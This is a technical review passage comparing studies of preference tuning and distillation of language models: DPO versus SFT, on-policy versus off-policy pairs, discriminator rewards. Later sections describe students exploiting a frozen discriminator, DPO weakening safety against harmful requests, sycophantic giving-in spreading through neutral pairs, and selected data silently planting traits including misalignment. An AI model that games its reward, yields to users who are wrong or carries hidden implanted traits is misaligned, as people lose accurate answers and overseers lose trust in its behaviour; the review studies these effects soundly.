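Pan and colleagues started from the same Tülu 3 checkpoint as Geng and colleagues and concluded that the quality of the chosen answers matters most. The two groups' results on the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers differ less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that widening an already clear gap adds little. Geng and colleagues also tested very narrow gaps, where widening the gap has most of its effect.

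The two papers disagree about whether better chosen answers still help once the gap between chosen and rejected answers is wide enough. Pan and colleagues saw continued gains, while Geng and colleagues saw almost none once the chosen answers passed the student's own level. They varied quality in different ways. Geng and colleagues changed which Qwen model wrote the chosen answers and paired each answer with one from a smaller Qwen model. Pan and colleagues had a reward model rank five answers to each prompt, so their better answers were also the ones that model scored higher. If Pan and colleagues' worst chosen answers were below the student's level, both papers could be right, because Geng and colleagues also found smaller gains when the chosen answers were below that level.

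The two papers also used different tests. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen answers made by far the largest difference on AlpacaEval 2, which is only one of the eleven tests that Geng and colleagues average. Yet even on AlpacaEval 2, the student that learned from Qwen 2.5 3B's answers reached 36.1, close to the 36.5 that Pan and colleagues got by pairing the best of five answers with the worst. That student trained on several times as many prompts, so the comparison is rough, but its score is hard to reconcile with the view that the chosen answers limit how good the student can get. The results with Qwen 2.5 1.5B's answers are even harder to reconcile with that view, because the student already scored higher than that model on nearly every test and still improved on most of them.

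Scoring the student's own answers with the reward model that Pan and colleagues used would show which of the chosen answers in their data were better than the student's. If raising the quality of the chosen answers well above the student's level kept improving results on tests with fixed answers, that quality would matter more than Geng and colleagues allow. If only AlpacaEval 2 results kept improving, the more likely explanation would be that the student was learning a style that both the reward model and the test's judge prefer.

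## Training on the model's own answers or on other models' answers

Even the weak pairs Geng and colleagues used contained other models' text. In a stricter design, the student writes both answers in every pair, so only the labels come from outside. Researchers call answers on-policy if the student wrote them during training or shortly before it, and off-policy otherwise.

A simple argument makes any gain from on-policy pairs look like preference learning:

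1. To imitate a teacher, a student must train on the teacher's answers.
2. A student that writes both answers in every pair trains only on its own.
3. Its own answers teach it nothing without labels. If a coin toss decided which answer to prefer, the upward and downward pushes would cancel on average.
4. So if the student improves, it must have learned from the labels which answers are better.

The first premise is false, because a teacher can also pass on its way of answering through scores. The conclusion also overlooks that labels can help in more than one way. They can pick out good answers for the student to imitate, or they can show how a better answer differs from a worse one. SFT on the winning answers uses labels only to pick, and there is a limit to what that can do. If a student with distribution $\pi_\theta$ writes two answers and a judge picks one, the winners follow the distribution

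$$\pi_w(y)=2\,\pi_\theta(y)\,\Pr(y\text{ beats another of the student's answers})\;\le\;2\,\pi_\theta(y)$$

One round of SFT on the winners can therefore raise the probability of any answer by at most a factor of two, or a factor of $N$ if the judge picks from $N$ answers, while DPO has no such limit.

Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) compared the two on Ash, a mental-health chatbot, in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*. They trained a value model to predict how real users would behave after a reply, including whether they would return in the following days. Llama 3.3 70B then rewrote its weakest replies in real conversations several times, and the researchers paired the versions with the highest and lowest predicted value. To test the trained students, they continued 1,500 real conversations with simulated users and had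 a separate model predict whether each user would come back.

| Method | Change in predicted return rate (points) |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of 8 replies, no training | +2.39 |
| Picking the best of 64 replies, no training | +3.74 |
| SFT on the winning replies | +0.64 |
| DPO on the pairs | +5.66 |
| Reinforcement learning on fresh replies | +7.41 |

SFT on the winning replies achieved about a ninth of DPO's gain, and DPO also did better than picking the best of 64 replies. The student had no teacher's text to copy, and imitating its own best replies explains little of DPO's gain. But a model can score well on predicted return rate with useless replies. IPO, another preference-tuning loss, scored +7.01 with a student whose replies had collapsed into a repeated filler token. The results therefore suggest that comparisons change a student more than selection does, but they are weaker evidence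 that comparisons make it a better chatbot. In a live test with about 6,700 users in each group, a model trained on such comparisons raised next-day return by 2.15 points over the company's existing model, but the test had no SFT version.

### What else changes with the author

A judge's labels may give the student information it lacks. For example, if the judge can solve a mathematics problem that the student usually gets wrong, its labels identify which of the student's attempts were right. The student can learn from them without copying the judge's wording, so this isn't imitation, but the gain still depends on a stronger model. On-policy answers help to show whether a student copied a teacher's text, but testing whether it needed a stronger model at all requires a weak judge or the self-judging controls described earlier.

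On-policy and off-policy pairs are also hard to compare because they differ in ways other than which model wrote the answers, and any of these differences could change the result. Other models' answers may be better or worse than the student's, and two answers from different models usually differ more than two from the same model. The student also assigns much higher probability to its own answers.

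Two papers examine why on-policy answers help. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) sorts training methods by whether the student keeps writing new answers and whether training makes bad answers less likely. PPO does both, DPO on fixed pairs does only the second, and SFT on chosen answers does neither. The paper tests these methods on bandit problems and artificial language tasks, and in full-scale training with data from AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback.

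Having the model write new answers during training and lowering the probability of bad ones both helped, and the two worked well together. They helped most when the starting model rarely gave the best answers. SFT trains the model to raise the probability of every good answer in the data, which is slow, whereas the other methods quickly concentrate probability on some of them. Writing new answers also lets a student approach a rare good answer in steps, since each round makes slightly better answers common enough to sample in the next. The student in Sharma and colleagues' bandit simulation could not do this because it sampled only from its starting distribution.

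Tajwar and colleagues found that SFT can do well by itself if the best answers are already likely. They think this is why Sharma and colleagues saw little difference between SFT and AI feedback, since the same model wrote the answers and supplied the preferences. On this account, a teacher's answers and on-policy sampling can partly substitute for each other, because both give a student good answers that it would rarely write.

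Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran a more tightly controlled test of the effect of sampling in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. Their offline students trained directly on a fixed set of preference pairs. Their online students trained on their own fresh answers, judged by a preference model that had been trained on the same pairs. Both kinds of student used the IPO loss and learned about quality from the same pairs, so the online students had no better source of knowledge.

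Tang and colleagues compared online and offline students that had moved equally far from their starting point, measured by KL divergence. The online students generally did better at the same distance, and they reached a higher peak on all four tasks, which covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and open conversation. The setup favoured the offline students, because Tang and colleagues tried many settings for them but kept one fixed set for the online students. They then tested five explanations for the gap.

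| Possible reason for the online advantage | What they found |
|---|---|
| Fresh answers cover more possibilities | Does not convincingly explain the gap |
| The fixed answers are too poor | Does not convincingly explain the gap |
| The preference model ranks answers better than an offline student does | Offline students ranked pairs better than online ones but wrote worse answers |
| The loss compares two answers | The gap remained with losses that do not |
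| The students are too small | The gap remained with larger students |

Offline training improved when the fixed answers resembled what the student would have written at the start, which suggests that part of the explanation is how likely the student was to write them. Cai and colleagues found nearly the opposite for rejected answers, which worked better when the student was unlikely to write them, but a teacher wrote the chosen answers in their pairs. Tang and colleagues trained T5 models, an older family, so the size of the advantage may differ for newer models. Still, their experiment shows that changing who writes the answers can matter substantially even when no stronger model is involved, so a difference between on-policy and off-policy training does not by itself measure imitation.

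### One judge for both kinds of pair

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, compared the two kinds of data with the judge held fixed. PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, labelled all the pairs. The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback. For the on-policy pairs, the student answered the same prompts twice. (GPT-4 kept some influence over the off-policy pairs, because each one included the UltraFeedback answer that GPT-4 had scored highest.)

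Three students each went through two rounds of DPO, in every order. Meta had already tuned one of them, Llama 3 8B Instruct, on preferences. The other two, Zephyr's SFT checkpoint and the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2, had only been through SFT. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores, with the change since the previous round in brackets.

| First round | Second round | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
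|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 |
| Off-policy | None | 27.73 (+3.14) | 20.77 (+12.65) | 5.97 (+0.16) |
| On-policy | None | 34.04 (+9.45) | 13.70 (+5.58) | 4.21 (−1.60) |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 27.83 (+0.10) | 23.77 (+3.00) | 6.44 (+0.47) |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 40.57 (+12.84) | 33.28 (+12.51) | 4.92 (−1.05) |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 36.36 (+2.32) | 22.22 (+8.52) | 5.73 (+1.52) |
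| On-policy | On-policy | 44.52 (+10.48) | 19.16 (+5.46) | 5.55 (+1.34) |

Llama 3 gained almost 20 points after two rounds of training on only its own answers. The judge, PairRM, was a twentieth of Llama 3's size and wrote none of the answers, so the gain is very unlikely to have come from imitating a stronger model. However, PairRM had learned from existing preference datasets, so its labels did pass on other people's or models' judgements. A stronger judge may not have helped much. When D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo to label Llama 3's answers, the model gained about 5 points on AlpacaEval 2, though they used half as many prompts and a different loss.

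In the first round, Zephyr gained more than twice as much from other models' answers as from its own. After that round, its own answers became far more useful. Phi-2's changes are too small to interpret, because a score near 5% on the test's 805 prompts has a standard error of up to about 0.8 points.

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the student has learned little about the judge's preferences and learns most from varied answers. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it learns most from good answers. To separate variety and quality from authorship, they also trained Zephyr on pairs in which Llama 3 had written both answers. Llama 3's answers were better than UltraFeedback's chosen ones, winning 58.8% of comparisons after length correction. But the two answers in a pair were less varied, meaning that Zephyr assigned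 them similar probabilities.

| Pairs used to train Zephyr | Gain in the first round | Gain after an off-policy round |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 12.65 | 3.00 |
| Both answers from Llama 3 | 5.41 | 8.55 |
| Both answers from Zephyr | 5.58 | 12.51 |

In the second round, training on Llama 3's answers gave Zephyr more than half of the gain over UltraFeedback that training on its own answers did. Without the length correction, Zephyr's final win rates were nearly the same, 37.0% with Llama 3's answers and 36.9% with its own. Much of the apparent benefit of training a model on its own answers can therefore come from using two good answers from the same source, even if that source is another model.

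### Is the first stage imitation?

The first stage looks a lot like imitation, judging by how Sun and colleagues identify it. They use PairRM to compare the student's answers with UltraFeedback's, and the student is in the first stage if it loses more than half of the comparisons. Before training, Llama 3 won 62%, Zephyr won 40% and Phi-2 won 23%. After one off-policy round, Zephyr won 66%. (The paper's formula for this score reverses the two counts, but its decision rule only makes sense with this reading.) The first stage therefore lasts as long as other models' answers are mostly better than the student's, which is when the student can gain by copying them. Zephyr's answers also more than doubled in length during the off-policy round, whereas they grew by about half when it trained on its own answers.

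The Llama 3 pairs contained better answers than the UltraFeedback pairs but helped only half as much, which imitation could still explain. Llama 3 wrote both answers in each of its pairs, so its style largely cancelled out. The two answers in an UltraFeedback pair usually came from different models, and the stronger model's answer was presumably preferred more often. DPO on UltraFeedback can therefore move the student toward whatever is typical of stronger models, including their style.

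SFT on the chosen answers would be a better test. Tunstall and colleagues tried something close to this, as described earlier, and found that SFT lowered the score while DPO raised it. Wholesale copying is therefore unlikely to explain Zephyr's gain. More likely, the student needed other models' text for clear examples of better and worse answers that it could not yet write itself.

If so, what Sun and colleagues call variety could be the quality gap. Two answers from different models tend to differ more in quality than two from the same model, and they did not hold that difference constant in the experiment. Repeating the first round with UltraFeedback pairs whose answers PairRM scored about equally would show whether variety helps without a quality gap.

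The two-stage rule also failed once for Zephyr. After an on-policy round, PairRM rated Zephyr's answers above UltraFeedback's 58% of the time, but a further on-policy round helped less than an off-policy one. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the quality of Zephyr's answers, which won only 46% of comparisons under AlpacaEval's length-corrected method, so a student's stage depends on the judge. The rule was more accurate for two other weak students, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Pythia 6.9B, which did better with off-policy pairs in every comparison. Results were similar with another preference loss, SLiC-HF, except that Llama 3's score fell from 28.88 to 12.66 when on-policy training followed off-policy training.

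### Adding a few on-policy pairs

A small share of on-policy pairs can have a large effect. Pan and colleagues replaced 10% or 20% of a fixed UltraFeedback dataset with new pairs that included the student's own answers. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores for two versions of the dataset.

| Chosen answers in the fixed data | No on-policy pairs | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (mean reward −0.93) | 34.5 | 39.4 | 39.2 |
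| Poor (mean reward −4.18) | 25.8 | 27.7 | 27.4 |

Replacing about 4,000 pairs added 4.9 points when the chosen answers were good and 1.9 when they were poor. The smaller gain may be overstated, because the reward listed for the poor answers matches that of a dataset that scored 26.7 elsewhere in the paper. Pan and colleagues conclude that on-policy data increase the benefit of good chosen answers but can't make up for poor ones.

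However, these pairs do not test whether a student can learn from its own answers alone, because one answer in every pair still came from another source. The student wrote eight answers to each selected prompt, and a reward model picked the best. That answer was paired with the original chosen answer, and whichever had the higher reward became the new chosen answer. When the original answer won, the student learned to prefer it to its own best attempt, which is close to the setup in which DPO approximates SFT. Imitation could explain why the quality of the chosen answers mattered so much, since good original answers would win more often and give the student more to copy.

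It is probably not the whole explanation. The mixture beat both SFT on the same good answers (35.8) and online DPO (37.6). The gain was also uneven across tests. GSM8K rose from 80.8 to 82.2, but TruthfulQA fell from 58.6 to 56.7. Pairing the best of the student's eight answers with the worst would show how much of the improvement depends on text from another source.

### Imitation without the teacher's text

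In on-policy distillation, the student writes every answer and still learns to imitate a teacher. It works as follows:

1. The student answers a prompt.
2. The teacher processes that answer and gives the probability that it would have written each token, given the text so far.
3. Each token's score is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's.
4. Training makes tokens with high scores more likely, and the student writes new answers.

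Write $\pi_T$ for the teacher. The scores of the tokens in an answer add up to the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for the whole answer, so training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_T(y\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=-\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)$$

This objective reaches its maximum of zero only when the student's distribution matches the teacher's. It is also the RLHF objective from the first section with $\beta=1$ and $\log(\pi_T/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward, so the student is rewarded for resembling the teacher rather than for being correct.

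SFT on the teacher's answers ideally gives the same result as on-policy distillation, but it minimises the divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. That penalises the student for giving low probability to anything the teacher might write, so a small student may spread its probability over answers it can't write well. On-policy distillation instead penalises the student for writing things the teacher would not. It also corrects the student partway through answers that contain its own mistakes, which may never appear in the teacher's answers.

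*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods using the same teacher (Qwen3 30B-A3B), student (Qwen3 4B) and mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition problems.

| Training | Author of the training answers | Signal from the teacher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 15.6 |
| SFT | Teacher | Its answers | 17.3 |
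| On-policy distillation | Student | Token probabilities | 32.8 |
| ExOPD | Student | Token probabilities | 35.3 |
| Rubrics | Student | Checks against written criteria | 45.9 |
| Teacher itself | | | 56.5 |

ExOPD, the method from *Learning beyond Teacher*, gives the reward extra weight. On-policy distillation gained ten times as much as SFT, although both imitate the same model. The settings may have suited SFT badly, but the difference is large enough to suggest that when SFT on a teacher's answers fails, as it did for Geng and colleagues and in *Olmo 3*, the student may still gain a lot from imitating that teacher in another way.

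The rubric method uses the teacher as a judge of quality. The teacher writes four answers to each problem and compares them with eight from the student. It turns the differences into 4 to 12 weighted criteria, then checks every student answer against them without being told who wrote it. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In one example, an answer that met criteria worth 17 of 22 points scored 0.77, while another that guessed the result after a made-up derivation scored 0.23. This is closer to preference learning, because the criteria concern the solution and not how the teacher would word it. But the student still depends on a teacher that knows how to solve the problem.

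An answer's resemblance to the teacher's output can be a very poor guide to its correctness. On a fixed set of answers to problems from one competition, Hong and colleagues measured how often two signals ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. The rubric reward did so 90% of the time and the teacher's log-likelihood only 35%, which is worse than guessing. This may be because the teacher assigns higher probability to fluent but flawed reasoning than to correct reasoning in an unfamiliar style. The result doesn't mean that on-policy distillation rewards mistakes, since its signal also subtracts the student's log-probability and scores each token separately, and students trained with it doubled their accuracy.

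### A discriminator as the reward

On-policy distillation needs the teacher's token probabilities, which companies often keep private. The adversarial method of Chi and colleagues, introduced earlier as a case of imitation with a preference loss, needs only the teacher's text. It begins with one pass of SFT on the teacher's answers, during which a scoring model, the discriminator, learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. Training then alternates between the student and the discriminator. The student writes several answers to a prompt, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of those the discriminator scores as more like the teacher's. The discriminator then trains on the student's new answers so that it stays accurate as the student changes.

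GPT-5-Chat was the teacher. GPT-4o scored each student's answers against its own reference answers, with 50 meaning equal quality. The table gives scores on held-out prompts from LMSYS-Chat, the training source, and average scores on three other test sets.

| Model | LMSYS-Chat: before | SFT | Adversarial | Other tests: before | SFT | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
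| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 51.7 | | | 49.8 | | |

The adversarial method beat SFT for every student, and human raters mostly agreed with that ranking. Chi and colleagues describe the 14B student as comparable to its teacher, but this evaluator's scores are too coarse to support that claim. On the other tests, it rated the 14B model almost as highly as GPT-5-Chat even before training.

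Skipping the SFT pass for the 7B student lowered its LMSYS-Chat score from 50.8 to 49.7, still above the SFT baseline's 49.2. That student never trained on the teacher's text, but its reward measured only how closely it resembled the teacher. Counting shared wording would not have revealed this kind of imitation. Of two 14B students, the one trained with SFT shared more short word sequences with GPT-5-Chat than the one trained adversarially, but it scored lower.

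The discriminator has to keep learning. When Chi and colleagues froze it, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens, unlike anything the teacher wrote. An updated discriminator stops rewarding the traits that separated the teacher's answers from the student's once the student has caught up, but a frozen one keeps rewarding them. Fixed rejected answers can make DPO overshoot in much the same way.

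Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* that an ideal discriminator returns the log ratio of the teacher's probability for an answer to the student's. If the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and the student does the opposite, A scores $\log 16$, or about 2.8, higher than B, regardless of which answer is better.

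They also repeated the comparison with SFT, using two students and three judges unrelated to the teacher. The adversarial method led with every judge, by 0.1 to 1.9 points for Qwen2.5 7B and 1.1 to 2.4 for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four test sets. Their version trains the discriminator partly on answers from the student's last few updates, so that it still recognizes mistakes the student has only just stopped making. This added another 1.0 to 2.0 points.

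For mathematics, rewarding resemblance to the teacher's answers worked much less well than rewarding quality. In a separate experiment with GPT-5.2 as the teacher, Hong and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B in three ways. Average accuracy on the four competition sets rose by 3.8 points with the adversarial method, which rewards resemblance, by 31.1 with a judge that gave each answer a single score, and by 33.7 with rubrics. The student wrote the answers in all three cases, so knowing who wrote them does little to show which kind of learning took place. The table separates who writes the answers from what the training signal rewards. Pairs of a student's answer and a teacher's answer, like those of Pan and colleagues, fall between its rows.

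| | Signal rewards resemblance to a teacher | Signal rewards quality |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher or other models write the answers | SFT on the teacher's answers: imitation | Preference tuning on judged pairs such as UltraFeedback: possibly both, since better answers often come from stronger models |
| Student writes the answers | On-policy and adversarial distillation: imitation, even with no teacher text | Preference tuning or reinforcement learning with a judge, value model or rubric: preference learning, though a strong judge can pass on what it knows |

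## Traits and shortcuts that come with a stronger model's answers

As well as improving, a student model may pick up habits that nobody meant to teach it, which are another kind of evidence about how it learned. A student that copies its teacher may adopt many of the teacher's unrelated habits, which we wouldn't expect if it had learned only which answers are better.

### Stronger chosen answers and weaker safety

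Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, used DPO to tune six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on pairs from different sources. All six had first gone through SFT on 100,000 examples, half of them about safety. To test general ability, they built every version of the pairs from the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts. On five multiple-choice tests, the source of the answers hardly mattered, and each model's averages stayed within two points of one another. (These averages hide some movement. With GPT-4o's answers as chosen, one Mistral model scored 11 points higher on TruthfulQA and 6 points lower on MMLU than with its own.)

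They then repeated the training with 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. GPT-4o rated each student's answers to 100 harmful requests on a harmfulness scale of 1 to 5. The attack success rate is the share of answers rated 5. A cruder measure counts every answer without a stock refusal phrase. The table shows both measures averaged over the six students, and lower is safer.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | What decided the label | Attack success (GPT-4o) | Attack success (phrases) |
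|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's | Student's | Source | 54% | 77% |
| A larger open model's | Student's | Source | 55% | 85% |
| The dataset's preferred answer | Student's | Source | 57% | 86% |
| Best from six small models | Worst from the same six | Reward model | 28% | 63% |
| Best from eleven models, including GPT-4o | Worst from the same eleven | Reward model | 22% | 36% |
| The dataset's preferred answer | The dataset's other answer | People | 26% | 74% |
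| Student's best | Student's worst | Reward model | 14% | 54% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety best from their own answers. GPT-4o's ratings supported this for all six students, but the pool of eleven models did best or tied for best every time on the cruder measure.

The labels probably matter more than Wang and colleagues' conclusion suggests. In the three worst datasets, nobody checked which answer was safer. When a reward model did check, attack success was far lower, even though GPT-4o and four large models were still in the pool. The strength of the model that wrote the preferred answers doesn't seem to be the problem, because the dataset's own preferred answers, which came from modest Alpaca models, did as badly as GPT-4o's. A cleaner test would have the reward model relabel the pairs of GPT-4o and student answers. Wang and colleagues describe such a variant,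 but their main safety results don't include it.

Imitation is an unlikely explanation, because GPT-4o presumably refuses most harmful requests and copying it should have made the students safer. But Wang and colleagues report neither safety scores from before DPO nor results from SFT on GPT-4o's answers, so it is unclear whether the worst pairs made the students less safe or merely failed to make them safer.

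The paper's explanation is that the students found a shortcut. A simple linear classifier separated GPT-4o's answers from the student's almost perfectly, and the DPO loss on these pairs fell close to zero within a few steps. When the student wrote both answers, the classifier's scores for the two overlapped and the loss fell slowly.

A fast drop in DPO's loss can do damage because the updates shrink as the loss falls. If the student already separates the two answers by tone, the pair has almost no further effect on training, whatever information about safety it contains.

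Chosen and rejected answers can be easy to tell apart and still teach the student something useful. For example, a classifier would do very well if every chosen answer refused and every rejected one complied. Across all their datasets, Wang and colleagues found the lowest attack success where the classifier did moderately well, which fits the idea that a preference has to be detectable but not trivial to detect.

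They also tried to remove the shortcut, using pairs that each contained the dataset's preferred answer and a student's own. Attack success was 51% before any changes, 49% after they matched the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers, 53% when they kept only pairs with equally relevant answers, and 60% after they stripped out stray formatting. With 100 requests, each figure has a standard error of about five points, so none of these changes clearly helped. They didn't repeat the controls on the GPT-4o pairs.

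### How recognisable an author is

Such controls may fail because almost everything a model writes contains signs of which model wrote it. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to identify which model wrote an answer.

| Task | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Five commercial chat models | 97.1% | 20% |
| Four open models of similar size | 96.3% | 25% |
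| The same four, told to write one short paragraph | 93.0% | 25% |
| The same four, told to use plain text | 91.4% | 25% |
| Four sizes of Qwen2.5 | 59.8% | 25% |
| One model, two ways of sampling | At most 59.6% | 50% |

Shuffling the words of each answer barely reduced the classifier's accuracy, and accuracy stayed above 90% after another model had reworded or translated the answers. Matching answers on length or format therefore leaves most of the differences that reveal which model wrote them. These differences are smaller when both answers come from one model family, though the classifier could still tell two sizes of Qwen2.5 apart 63% to 86% of the time. They nearly disappear only when the same model writes both answers.

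When the preferred answer is always the one from the stronger model, DPO in effect trains the student to recognise which source wrote an answer. If the two sources are equally common, the hidden reward in Pan and colleagues' formula is exactly the log-odds that the stronger model wrote the answer. Signs of the stronger model's skill raise this reward, but so does any other trait that distinguishes its answers, and phrasing is usually easier to learn than sound judgement.

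### Giving in to a user who is wrong

One such habit is sycophantic agreement, or abandoning a correct answer because the user objects. Blank, Ying and colleagues traced how the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model acquired it in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. After each answer, the user objected in one of eleven ways, such as "Are you sure?", without suggesting another option. The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer.

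The rate was 12.5% after SFT and 31.6% after DPO. Half of the DPO data were the pairs described earlier, in which Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected answers from the outputs of 23 models. Training on the Qwen pairs alone raised the rate to 38.1%, compared with 21.1% for the GPT-4.1-judged pairs alone. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels on the Qwen pairs, the rate fell to 0.6%.

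The data contains almost no examples of a model giving in. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 of about 260,000. When exactly one of two answers endorsed a false claim by the user, it was labeled as the chosen answer only 10.6% of the time. So the habit of giving in can't be a preference that the judges or developers built into the labels.

Blank and colleagues also had other pairs of models answer the prompts from the Qwen half of the data. The table shows some of these runs, which all start from the same checkpoint at 12.5%. The figures in brackets are the sycophancy rates of the models that wrote the answers.

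| Chosen author | Rejected author | Student after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | 29.8% |
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | 15.8% |
| Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 36.5% |
| Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 3B (26.3%) | 13.8% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
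| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |

Imitation explains these results poorly. In the first three rows, the same model wrote the chosen answers, yet the student's rate ranges from 15.8% to 38.1% depending on which model wrote the rejected ones. Qwen3 14B gives in less often than the student did before training, so imitating it should have lowered the student's rate, but training on its answers nearly tripled that rate. Llama 3.1 8B gives in almost half the time, yet training on its answers hardly changed the student's rate when another sycophantic model wrote the rejected answers.

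By the test proposed earlier, in which only preference learning depends on the rejected answers, the student learned a preference, though not the intended one. Imitation may still have contributed, since SFT on the chosen answers from the full mixture also raised the rate, to 21.3%. That rise was a little under half of the one DPO produced on the same data. Six other preference-tuning losses raised the rate at least as much as DPO did.

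Blank and colleagues explain the results by the ratio of the sycophancy rates of the two models that wrote the answers. Over 15 pairs of models, the log of this ratio accounted for 76% of the variation between students. Within the Qwen family, though, model size fits the results better. Qwen3 14B is sycophantic slightly less often than Qwen3 4B, so under their explanation, training a student to prefer the 14B model's answers should have lowered its sycophancy rate a little. Instead, the rate nearly doubled. Training the student to prefer the 4B model's answers lowered the rate to 6.6%.

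The student may therefore have picked up something broader, such as a readiness to reconsider. The test can't distinguish that from sycophancy, because every first answer was right and any change of mind counts against the model. Qwen3 0.6B's rate of 0.6% doesn't show much firmness either, because it switched 59% of the time when the user named a specific wrong option.

The result holds for Tülu 3 as well as Olmo 3. Tülu 3's official DPO stage, which used judged answers from many models, lowered the student's rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts but had Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B write the answers, the rate rose to 27.0%.

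### How neutral pairs can carry a habit

In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) offer a mechanism by which preference data can pass on a trait. They give a model an instruction, such as to reply in Spanish, and measure how much the instruction changes the log-probability of each answer in an ordinary preference dataset. A pair scores highly if the instruction raises the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one. They keep the highest-scoring pairs and train a student on them without the instruction. The student then answers in Spanish, although the dataset contains no Spanish.

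Their explanation is that nearly every pair leans slightly toward or away from any given behaviour. As a rough example, suppose pairs lean toward a habit by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1. Over $n$ pairs, the lean adds up to $0.01\,n$, while the random part grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. Both equal 100 at 10,000 pairs, but at 100,000 pairs the lean is 1,000 and the random part is about 316.

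Sycophancy followed a similar pattern. The student's rate was 14.3% with 10,000 of the Qwen pairs, 27.3% with 50,000 and 33.0% with 100,000. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious examples from the DPO data didn't reduce sycophancy, as one would expect if all the Qwen pairs push the student toward it.

These effects don't require the student to be related to the model that scored the pairs. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) selects pairs with one small OLMo model and trains five students on them, including four unrelated to that model. Depending on the instruction, all five became more sycophantic or more misaligned than students trained on random pairs. Aden-Ali and colleagues suggest that the method may work less well on SFT data, which tend to be less varied. That might partly explain why the contrast changed sycophancy more than SFT did.

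### Traits that pass through imitation alone

A trait can also spread without any rejected answers. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to love owls and had it write only lists of numbers. After SFT on those lists, a fresh copy of the same model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. They call this effect subliminal learning, and they also found it when a misaligned teacher wrote correct solutions to school mathematics problems. About 8% of its student's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1% for controls.

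In their experiments with language models, it worked only when teacher and student began as the same model or as close relatives. They also proved a theorem that helps to explain why. For a squared-error loss, the core of the argument is short. Suppose the teacher is the student's starting model after a small change $\Delta_T$ to its parameters, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on the training inputs. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. One small training step toward them changes the student's parameters by $\Delta_S=\eta J^\top J\Delta_T$, where $\eta$ is the step size, so that

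$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\;\ge\;0$$

The student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. The argument fails if the two models have different starting points, because they then don't share the same $J$.

Transfer between unrelated models can still happen, but it is usually much weaker. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) repeated the number experiment many times with small Pythia models and counted the students whose preference for the animal exceeded that of every control. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students did, and the typical gain was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both initial parameters and training data order, 19% did, and the typical gain was under one point.

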